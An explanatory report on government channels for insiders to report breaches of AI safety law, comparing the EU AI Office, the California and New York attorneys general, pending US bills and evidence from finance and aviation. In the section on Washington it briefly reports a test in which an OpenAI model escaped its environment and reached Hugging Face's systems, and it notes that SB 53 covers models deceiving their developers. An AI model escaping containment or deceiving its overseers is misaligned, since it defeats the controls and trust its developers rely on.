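# Confidential government reporting channels for breaches of AI safety obligations

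## What is a confidential government reporting channel for AI safety breaches?

A confidential government reporting channel lets someone who works for a company, or closely with it, tell a public authority that the company has broken the law, while the authority keeps that person's name from the employer and the public. Finance, nuclear power and aviation have had such channels for decades. They are new in artificial intelligence because, until recently, hardly any laws imposed safety duties on AI developers. California, New York and the European Union have now enacted AI safety obligations, which are legal duties on developers concerning risk, such as publishing and following a safety plan or reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A breach of these duties may leave no trace outside the company, so the people best placed to notice it are insiders, who learn of it through their job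 or another professional connection with the developer.

Suppose an engineer works on the safety-testing team of a large AI developer in California. The company has published a safety framework, a document describing how it will look for dangers in its models and what it will do about them. In the framework, the company promises to test before every release whether the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. After a rival launches early, the company rushes out its own model. A week later, the engineer learns from the records that nobody ran the test.

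If the framework is only a voluntary promise, she has little legal protection. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of law, and skipping a voluntary test violates none. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which the legal research institute wrote before California acted, called this the most important gap in the statute. Federal trade-secret law has the same limit. It protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can tell her manager, keep quiet, resign, or talk to a journalist. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, work through a similar case, in which a company learns that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards and misdescribes the test results. They think an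 enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, but an employee whom the company fired for giving a confidential warning would have uncertain legal recourse.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The missing test is therefore now a violation, for which the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million in court. She can report it through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Her employer is not allowed to punish her for calling, and nobody can use the state's public records law to demand a copy of her report. The Attorney General might still not act on it.

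### The parts of a channel

Such a call is worth making only if several legal elements are in place. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known to lawyers as the Whistleblower Directive, sets them out most fully. It gives rules for how member states should build channels for reporting breaches of EU law in many fields, from food safety to finance.

A reporting channel needs a receiving authority with staff assigned to read reports. The Directive requires each member state to name its authorities, give them adequate resources and train the people who handle reports. A law can forbid retaliation without designating such an office, and LawAI treats creating one as a separate choice for legislators. LawAI recommends a designated office because it gives hesitant insiders an obvious place to go and some assurance that their information will reach people equipped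 to use it. The office may also ease companies' worries about their trade secrets.

The authority needs a list of reportable breaches (the material scope) and a rule about who may use the channel or claim its protection (the personal scope). The Directive defines both broadly. Its material scope includes reasonable suspicions of a breach and attempts to conceal one. Its personal scope includes contractors' staff, shareholders, former employees and job applicants. Under the standard of reasonable belief, the law protects the engineer even if her report is wrong, as long as a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have believed it true.

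Under the Directive, only authorised staff may know the identity of the person reporting, or any detail that could reveal it, unless she explicitly agrees otherwise. There is an exception for investigations and court proceedings where the law requires disclosure. Because secrecy can fail, she is also protected from retaliation, which means any harm an employer does to a person because of a report, from dismissal to blacklisting across the industry.

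The remaining part is a duty to respond. Without it, an insider cannot tell whether officials are working on her report or have forgotten it, so she cannot judge whether to try elsewhere. Under the Directive, an authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months, or six in justified cases, it must tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. SB 53 sets no such deadlines for the Attorney General. It does require monthly progress updates, but only for people who report to the developer itself.

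A reporting channel can open before legal protection for the people who use it takes effect. The European Commission opened a secure tool for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026), but legal protection against retaliation for such reports began only on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). For about eight months, AI insiders who used the tool were not yet guaranteed the Directive's protection.

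### Five neighbouring routes

An internal channel carries the same information to the developer's own managers or board, while an external channel carries it to a public authority. SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal process that accepts anonymous reports, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a test was skipped, an internal report may be the quickest remedy, since the company can run the test itself. It is much less useful when the people who receive the report decided to skip the test. SB 53 partly addresses this because it does not require the quarterly sharing with an officer or director accused in the report, but that won't help much if the whole leadership made the decision.

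Companies write their own incident reports to the government. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The engineer's discovery that nobody ran a test would never appear in such a report, because the statutory definition covers only certain harms that have already happened and models that deceive their own developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. When there has been an incident, an insider can reveal that the company failed to report it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists this failure among the violations that any employee may now report with protection.

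The European Commission handles consumer complaints separately from reports by insiders. Its *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any person or organisation, but complainants must identify themselves and may not use it for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, the large multi-purpose models that underlie chatbots and other products. Those duties require developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for risk, so a member of the public could not use the tool to complain that such an evaluation never took place. A business that has built its product on the model could complain through a different channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Of the three channels, only the one for insiders accepts anonymous reports.

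Software vulnerability disclosure is a more cooperative practice. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker, who ideally repairs it before anyone publishes the details, and nobody need have broken a law. It can overlap with breach reporting. Bullock and Arnold explain that a bill now before the US Congress would protect insiders who report security weaknesses that could let foreign states or others steal a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Suppose the server holding the weights has a weak password. That is a vulnerability, and the obvious response is to tell the security team. If the company's published framework promises stronger protection, the password is also evidence of a breach, and the external channel should accept a report of it.

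The last of the five is going to the press or directly to the public. Two former insiders did so in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, explained his resignation in a post on X and later told New York City Council that the companies were being "extremely reckless", as reported in The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). David Robinson left OpenAI and criticised its safety culture in an essay for The Atlantic, which Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises. Neither article describes the man as having revealed confidential material, so neither gives grounds for calling what he did a leak. Both men were arguing about how an industry behaves, and little of that argument would suit a channel for reporting breaches of law.

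The engineer, by contrast, has a specific and probably confidential fact. If she gives it to a newspaper, she is not disclosing to a recipient on SB 53's protected list, and the trade-secret immunity does not cover her either. The Whistleblower Directive protects some public disclosures, such as when an authority has received a report and not taken appropriate action in time, or when the whistleblower has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public. Whether the reporting channel works can therefore affect whether she may later speak publicly.

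### Confidential and anonymous reports

A report is confidential if the receiving authority knows who made it but hides that person's identity from everyone else, and anonymous if even the authority does not know. Everyday usage does not distinguish the two. For example, in September 2026 New York's Attorney General urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices "confidentially" through a portal that also accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

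If officials know who the engineer is, they can call her back, ask how she came to see the test records and judge whether she could tell a missing test from a misfiled one. They can also step in if her employer retaliates against her. If they do not know who she is, no careless or hostile official can reveal her identity, but they may have only one message and no way to ask her about it. The EU AI Office's tool partly solves this problem. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, a reporter can use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions without giving a name.

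The Directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. It protects anonymous reporters who are later identified and suffer retaliation, provided that they meet the ordinary conditions for protection. This matters in a small team, where the content of a report alone may reveal who wrote it.

### From exit agreements to binding duties

Much of the pressure to protect AI insiders came from a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, wrote that the agreement forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In two cases that Vox reviewed, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal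 Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, refused. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. *OpenAI Exodus*, a chronicle of departures from the company, puts the equity he was prepared to lose at 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, value it at nearly $2 million. According to Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Kokotajlo was still bound by the ordinary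 confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

On 4 June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind; six of the thirteen withheld their names. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies, which might be the ones neglecting the problem. They also said that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

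They addressed their demands to the companies, which is a little surprising because they trusted the companies so little. They asked for an end to agreements that forbid criticism, a culture that tolerates it, and a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed. In return, they accepted that insiders should try an adequate anonymous process before going public, once one existed.

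Legislators have since responded to the complaint about illegality mostly by widening the range of things AI developers can break the law by doing or failing to do. They have largely kept the principle that the law protects reports of lawbreaking. LawAI's analysis of SB 53 calls it crucial that the law's requirements are binding, because California's existing whistleblower protections now cover any employee who reports a breach of them. The AI Act had a similar effect in Europe. New York's RAISE Act will add duties of its own from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. A hotline or portal could have existed in 2024, before these duties applied, but it could have done very little with a report of the engineer's missing test.

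Warnings about dangers that break no law are still poorly protected. SB 53 protects them only when they come from staff who work on safety incidents and concern a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold does not apply to reports that a developer has violated SB 53, although Sayidali and colleagues write as though it governed every safety disclosure under the statute. The federal bill would protect warnings of substantial and specific dangers well below the catastrophic threshold. It was still pending after its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to hurry it through in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

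Under California's SB 53, what an insider can report also depends partly on what her employer decided to promise, because the law prescribes the topics that a framework must address but lets the developer choose most of the actual commitments. If the framework had never mentioned the biological-weapons test, releasing the model without it might not have been a violation, as long as the company didn't lie about it. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them whether or not they have promised to.

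## Do insider reports reveal breaches that regulators would otherwise miss?

Officials can inspect only a little of what happens inside a company. If only insiders can see that a developer skipped a test, a reporting channel looks like a cheap way for the state to find out, because the developer's engineers already know.

The AI channels are too new to show how much of what insiders report would have come out anyway, and how soon. The evidence therefore has to come from older channels, mostly in finance.

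### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. The researchers started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders claimed that a company had misled them, then excluded smaller companies and suits that judges had dismissed or that settled for small sums. To identify who had exposed each alleged fraud, they searched about 800 news articles per case.

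The company itself brought roughly a third of the cases to light, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators for 13 per cent each, and auditors for 10.5 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices securities markets, found 7 per cent.

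Dyck and colleagues coded cases strictly. They credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which started the chain of events, rather than to Sherron Watkins, who is famous as the Enron whistleblower. They would also have credited the newspaper if an employee had secretly tipped off a reporter, so the 17 per cent figure may be too low.

Employees exposed more than twice as many frauds as the SEC did, but five in six frauds came to light in some other way. The study identifies who exposed each fraud first, but not who would have exposed it otherwise, or how much later. A fraud that an employee exposed in March might have collapsed by itself in June. The study also leaves out every fraud that never became public, where a reporting channel would matter most.

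Indirect evidence suggests that many insiders know about frauds and keep quiet. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in all other industries. Healthcare companies bill the government for much of their work, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for other differences between industries, and it is hard to explain unless employees elsewhere often have similar information and decide not to report it. Their reluctance would be understandable, since 82 per cent of the 17 named employees in the study said that their employers had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, gave employees new legal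 protection, but the researchers found no evidence that it had any effect.

### What happens when more people report

If silent insiders do exist, better terms for reporting should bring some of them forward, and their reports should be useful. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests this with something close to a natural experiment. Three US appeals court rulings, made at different times, strengthened the financial incentive to sue under the False Claims Act in some regions and left it unchanged in others, because an appeals court binds only the trial courts in its own region. The paper compares the regions before and after each ruling, using more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012.

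Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The Department of Justice looks into each case before deciding whether to join it, and its investigations became 36.5 per cent longer. This suggests that the extra lawsuits were not mostly junk, because the department would probably have dropped junk cases quickly. The percentage of cases that it joined rose by 3.2 per cent, and the percentage that ended in a settlement rose by 3 per cent.

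This is the best evidence that some insiders make useful reports only when the terms improve. But it concerns the size of a reward in an existing system, so it cannot show what would happen if a state opened a channel where none existed. The measures of quality are also indirect, because officials may spend a long time on a confusing case and companies sometimes settle weak cases to be rid of them.

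Whistleblower involvement is also associated with tougher enforcement. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examined cases that the US government had brought over false financial reporting. When a whistleblower was involved, firms and employees paid higher penalties, culpable executives served longer prison sentences and regulators began proceedings sooner. An earlier draft covered 1,133 firms between 1978 and 2012. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, 145 of them, or about 13 per cent, were associated with at least one whistleblower complaint. JD Supra reports that the draft put the extra penalties at more than $16 billion and found that whistleblowers lengthened the whole process by ten months. They may have given officials more to investigate.

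The $16 billion may not all be due to whistleblowers, because employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway. The draft controls for the number and type of violations, which reduces this problem, but no set of controls captures everything that makes a fraud serious. And because the sample includes only cases in which the government took action, the study cannot count the cases the government would otherwise have missed.

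A channel might also prevent breaches. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde compared firms that had faced whistleblower allegations with firms that had not, using government records of retaliation cases from 2003 to 2010, according to Constantine Cannon's *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused firms relative to the others, and stayed lower for at least two years after the year of the allegation. The accused firms had been more likely to misreport beforehand, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, so some of the fall may be a return to normal after a bad period, which the control group only partly corrects for.

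Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that a complaint warns managers that regulators may look at them more closely. In a confidential channel, however, managers may not learn of a report until officials act on it. Any deterrence before then has to come from managers knowing that somebody could report, an effect Wilde did not measure.

### The SEC's programme

The best-known channel in finance is the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in 2010. It pays people 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million.

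The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes two awards that show different ways an insider can help. In one case, a tip led the SEC to open an investigation into a possible ongoing fraud, and the whistleblower received about $2 million. In the other, the SEC was already investigating, and the whistleblower saved the staff a great deal of time by explaining complicated transactions and identifying witnesses and documents. That whistleblower received no money because the SEC had not yet collected any. Only the first whistleblower clearly told the SEC about something it did not know, but the SEC's totals include both kinds of case.

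The annual figures below come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), except for the more exact tip counts for 2023 and 2024, which come from Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024). The last two columns cover all SEC enforcement, including cases without a whistleblower. The adjusted sums leave out amounts that would distort the comparison, such as money a court treated as already paid in another case.

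| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Tips | Awards | Enforcement actions | Fines and repayments ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | about $600m | 784 | $4.9bn |
| 2024 | 24,980 | $255m | 583 | $8.1bn (adjusted: about $3.6bn) |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about $60m | 456 | $17.9bn (adjusted: about $2.7bn) |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | about $158m | 348 | $1.1bn (adjusted: $0.86bn) |

The number of tips is a poor measure of success. Two people sent the SEC nearly 7,000 tips in 2023, over 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Everyone else sent roughly 11,000 in each of the first two years and 15,000 in the third. This last increase may be due to artificial intelligence, which whistleblowers' lawyers say is producing a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026).

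Awards are not a much better measure. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 individual awards in 2026, up from 48 in 2025. But the SEC has to win a case before it can pay anyone, so the awards mostly reflect tips from earlier years.

A regulator can receive more tips and still take fewer enforcement actions. From 2023 to 2026, tips to the SEC rose by about 40 per cent, while its enforcement actions fell by more than half, to the lowest number since 1991. The agency had lost many of its enforcement staff, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026), and its new leaders say they prefer fewer, more serious cases.

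### Boeing before and after the door plug

Aviation is a closer parallel to AI safety than finance is, because the breaches concern safety procedures. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, found that the four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Workers had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and Boeing could not produce any record of the panel being opened.

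The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, already had a hotline for employees. The FAA says it received about a dozen reports about Boeing in 2023 and more than a hundred in the first five months of 2024.

Some of that increase must be due to publicity, since people notice more after an accident and report things they would once have let pass. A report is also not a confirmed breach. Still, it seems unlikely that Boeing's employees learned ten times as much about its factories in those months as in the whole previous year. It seems more likely that many already knew about problems but had not thought it safe or worthwhile to tell the FAA. If so, the channel was open, but most of the information arrived after an accident that might have been prevented. For AI, where an accident could be far worse, a channel that receives most of its reports only afterwards would be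 a failure.

Because there was no record of the repair to the panel, an inspector who checked that aircraft's paperwork would have found nothing wrong, but the people who opened the panel knew about the work.

### From ledgers to safety tests

Outsiders have strong financial reasons to look for corporate fraud, and they can find evidence of it in a company's accounts. In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, the company's shares fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around the revelation. Short sellers profit by anticipating such falls, and shareholders sue over their losses.

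A company can skip a safety test without making its model work worse for customers, losing investors money, or leaving a trace in its accounts. Outside researchers can probe a released model and may find that it gives dangerous help, but they cannot tell from its answers whether the company ran the test it had promised. They cannot probe a model that the company uses only internally. Because many of the usual ways of detecting a breach are missing, insiders should account for a larger share of the breaches that come to light than they do in finance. Nobody has the data to test this inference, but it seems strong to me.

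The same lack of outside evidence makes an insider's claim harder to check, though how much harder depends on the claim. Suppose the engineer says that nobody ran the biological-weapons test. If she is wrong, the company should be able to produce dated results in an afternoon. The authority needs only the power to ask for them and someone who can tell whether they are genuine.

Suppose instead that the company did run the test, but she thinks the team stopped before it had found out what the model could do. Her manager thinks the effort was reasonable. No record like a bank statement will settle this, and two competent experts might disagree about it in good faith. An authority without technical staff would have to rely on somebody's account, and the company can usually give a longer one.

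AI channels will also receive few reports, because the new duties on the most advanced models fall on only a few developers, whereas the SEC oversees more than 30,000 financial firms. A channel that receives three reports in a year might be failing, or it might have received every report there was to make. A study like the one by Dey and colleagues, which needed thousands of lawsuits, will not be possible for a long time, if ever.

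### Would audits or incident reports be enough?

A sceptic could accept all this and still prefer to spend the money on auditors, and evidence from finance gives that view some support. In October 2002, a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds that auditors exposed then rose from 6 per cent to 24 per cent, while new legal protection for employees had no measurable effect. Audits can also catch bad practices that everyone inside a company has come to regard as normal and so wouldn't think to report. After the door-plug accident, a six-week FAA audit found multiple failures to follow quality-control requirements at Boeing and its supplier.

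An auditor works largely from what the company hands over. The head of one large accounting firm, quoted by Dyck and colleagues, described an audit as an attestation based on information that the company provides. An AI auditor who receives forty test results may have no way of knowing that the company left out a forty-first. Auditors' own interests can also discourage them from exposing wrongdoing. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of those who had audited a fraudulent company without exposing it. AI auditors would face the same problem if developers chose and paid them. An insider can tell an auditor or an official where to look, so audits and insider reports work better together than either does alone.

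Mandatory incident reports are a weaker substitute for insider reports. They help officials learn from failures, but a skipped test like the one the engineer discovered would not by itself trigger one.

A reporting channel might also do harm. If any engineer can take a document to the government, managers may write fewer documents, share test results with only a few trusted people, or ask staff to raise doubts by phone. Safety work depends on people telling each other what they have found, so this secrecy could make a developer more dangerous as well as harder to inspect.

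The available evidence gives some reassurance that employees will still report internally. Dey and colleagues found that stronger rewards for going to the authorities did not reduce the proportion of whistleblowers who had raised the matter internally first. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used records from a company that runs internal hotlines for many US firms. They found that firms with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may be better at both inviting reports and obeying the law. Still, it suggests that many internal reports are usually a good sign, which gives managers a reason not to discourage them.

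Neither study measured whether managers write less down, which is the more serious part of the objection. The best reply is that any firm that expects a court or a regulator to demand its documents already has a reason to keep fewer of them, and a reporting channel adds only a little to that reason. Developers also have a reason to keep records, because they cannot prove they ran a test without a record of it. Legislators can strengthen that reason by making it a breach not to keep test records.

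It would be better still if companies fixed problems when their own staff raised them, but the evidence from False Claims Act lawsuits is discouraging. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found that half of the whistleblowers had gone to their employer first, and that they were less likely to do so where the firm was badly governed. In the later version, employees said that most firms ignored the issue, 10 per cent tried to cover it up and 6 per cent opened an internal investigation. These are only the employees' accounts, and a firm that fixed the problem would seldom have ended up in the sample.

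## Which public bodies receive AI reports today, and which are suited to the task?

At least three public offices now accept reports from insiders about AI safety breaches: the European Commission's AI Office and the attorneys general of California and New York. There are no results to compare yet, so any comparison has to rest on what each office could do with a report. The US Congress is still debating bills that would protect insiders or create a place to report, but few would do both.

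### The AI Office in Brussels

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its reporting tool has an anonymous inbox and accepts reports in any official EU language, with documents attached. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. The second deadline is useful because the AI Office shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities. A person who has reported to the wrong authority should find out in about three weeks, early enough to contact the right one.

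The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The European Commission mentions no residence requirement in its description of the tool, which matters because many of the largest developers are American. Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that insiders in the United States might take their concerns to Europe if no American office has the expertise to understand them.

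Employees in California who report to the European Commission would give up some legal cover. California's SB 53 protects reports made inside the company, to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority, but not to the Commission. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to officials in Brussels. An engineer fired in San Francisco would also have trouble enforcing a European directive, so her main protection would be the anonymity of the Commission's inbox.

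The tool accepts reports about general-purpose models and about AI systems for which the AI Office enforces the Act. If the 2026 omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act, transferred a class of systems between the AI Office and the national authorities, it also changed whether the tool accepts reports about them. Someone who works on a finished product, such as a recruitment system, may need to check who supervises it before reporting.

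The Commission's page about the tool gives no figures for its use. Anyone interpreting later figures will need to allow for the eight months before the Whistleblower Directive covered AI Act breaches as such. Pingen notes, however, that some insiders could already claim protection if the breach also concerned a field such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

### California's Attorney General

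An early draft of California's SB 53 directed AI insiders to a hotline the Attorney General already ran instead of creating a new channel. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a charity that advises AI insiders, approved of this because it made clear where to report. The charity was less sure that anyone answering the hotline could evaluate a claim about AI risk, and the draft did not provide for building that ability or consulting outside experts. Legislators changed the bill considerably before passing it, but the final law still sends insiders to the Attorney General, so the concern applies to it too.

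The Attorney General's office has since announced that it is hiring an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch. One expert may be enough to read the reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative estimates that only hundreds or low thousands of people are able to report the kind of risk the draft covered. If 1% of 2,000 such people each file a report in a given year, the office will receive 20 reports.

An office that receives reports also has to check them. Ganz and Koch give the example of a whistleblower who says that a model could help someone create a biological weapon. The office would have to understand the claim, test whether it is true and decide what to do. A single AI expert could understand the claim, but testing it takes access to the model and people who know some biology, and no office can get both by hiring one person.

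Insiders seem to doubt that the government can do any of this. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. But these people are also the most likely to call a hotline, so their low confidence is a practical problem even if it is not typical.

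SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised, aggregated information about insiders' reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. The first edition may contain little detail, because with only a handful of reports, a breakdown by subject could reveal to a developer which of its teams had contacted the state. Eligibility rules may also keep the number of reports low. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

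### New York's Attorney General

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to use her office's portal (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her request came more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect.

Until the RAISE Act takes effect in January, the Attorney General can use other laws. Mondaq lists New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security; the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with hacking; and the office's broad civil powers. Suppose an engineer had used the portal in October to report that her company skipped its biological-weapons test. None of these laws requires such a test, but if the company had told the public that it ran one, the Attorney General might have been able to treat the claim as deceptive. The RAISE Act will give the Attorney General a clearer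 legal basis for acting because it will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly.

The alert may have some effect even if nobody uses the portal. Mondaq's article advises AI companies to check that their internal reporting channels work, and warns that companies expecting an investigation may have to preserve documents. A company that follows this advice will find it harder to destroy records that an insider might later point to.

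On 17 November New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency, or ASSET. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will sit in the office's Economic Justice Division, lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in the office. This looks better than California's single expert because, if the unit hires well, the people who read a report, the people who can assess it and the lawyers who can sue over it will all work for the same official.

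The unit's remit is wide, though. Its priorities include data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, and a state ban on unsafe chatbot features for children begins in June 2027. These issues directly affect many more New Yorkers than a missing test at an AI company does, and an elected official will be under pressure to deal with them. Crowell & Moring's account doesn't give the unit's budget or staff numbers, so it is hard to tell how much attention the unit will have left for a few complicated reports about frontier models.

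### The gap in Washington

No federal agency in the United States has a dedicated channel for reports about AI safety or clear authority over the risks. Several could take an interest in part of a case. The SEC, for example, might act if a company misled investors about its testing, but an engineer who reported this would have to present a safety problem as a securities problem.

Sayidali and colleagues discuss a recent incident in which an OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking abilities, escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government, because federal protection for private-sector workers mostly covers specific kinds of wrongdoing. It is also unclear whom she should have warned. Police and prosecutors can investigate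 a break-in after it happens, but no agency was responsible for examining the test beforehand. SB 53 does not resolve this, because it protects reports to "a federal authority" and the federal government has not said which authority that should be.

Four proposals in Congress would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the oldest, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action since the referral.

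In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed up the bill's passage by unanimous consent, which one senator can block, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains about another bill. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500. Even if it passed, it would not create a reporting channel. Legisletter says it would protect people who take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. These recipients already exist, and a law against retaliation would not by itself give them staff who understand AI.

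In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. At the end of November, lawmakers were still arguing about what to add to the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong push to use it to restrict chip exports to China, so the amendment must compete for space and attention.

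The third proposal, a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give a firm legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Department of Commerce body that evaluates AI systems. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and lets it pay technical experts more than the usual civil service scale. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI. A separate section would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, but the summary names no office to receive those reports. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. California's hotline would stay open,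 but the state might be unable to enforce the duties that make the hotline useful.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its text of 22 July, has the opposite weakness. It would create a place to report, but none of its nine sections forbids retaliation against the people who report. Within 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set up a confidential way for developers and members of the public, including insiders, to report critical safety incidents. As in California, the engineer's missing test would not count as an incident. The lack of protection is odd, because the bill's author, Representative Jay Obernolte, also co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

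The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public. The reason is that anyone could use the mechanism, and a duty to study every message might leave the staff with no time for the serious ones. But this makes an insider's account of an incident less certain to be read than the account of the company that may have caused it. The AI Office avoids this problem by keeping a separate tool for people with a professional connection to the provider, and Congress could do the same.

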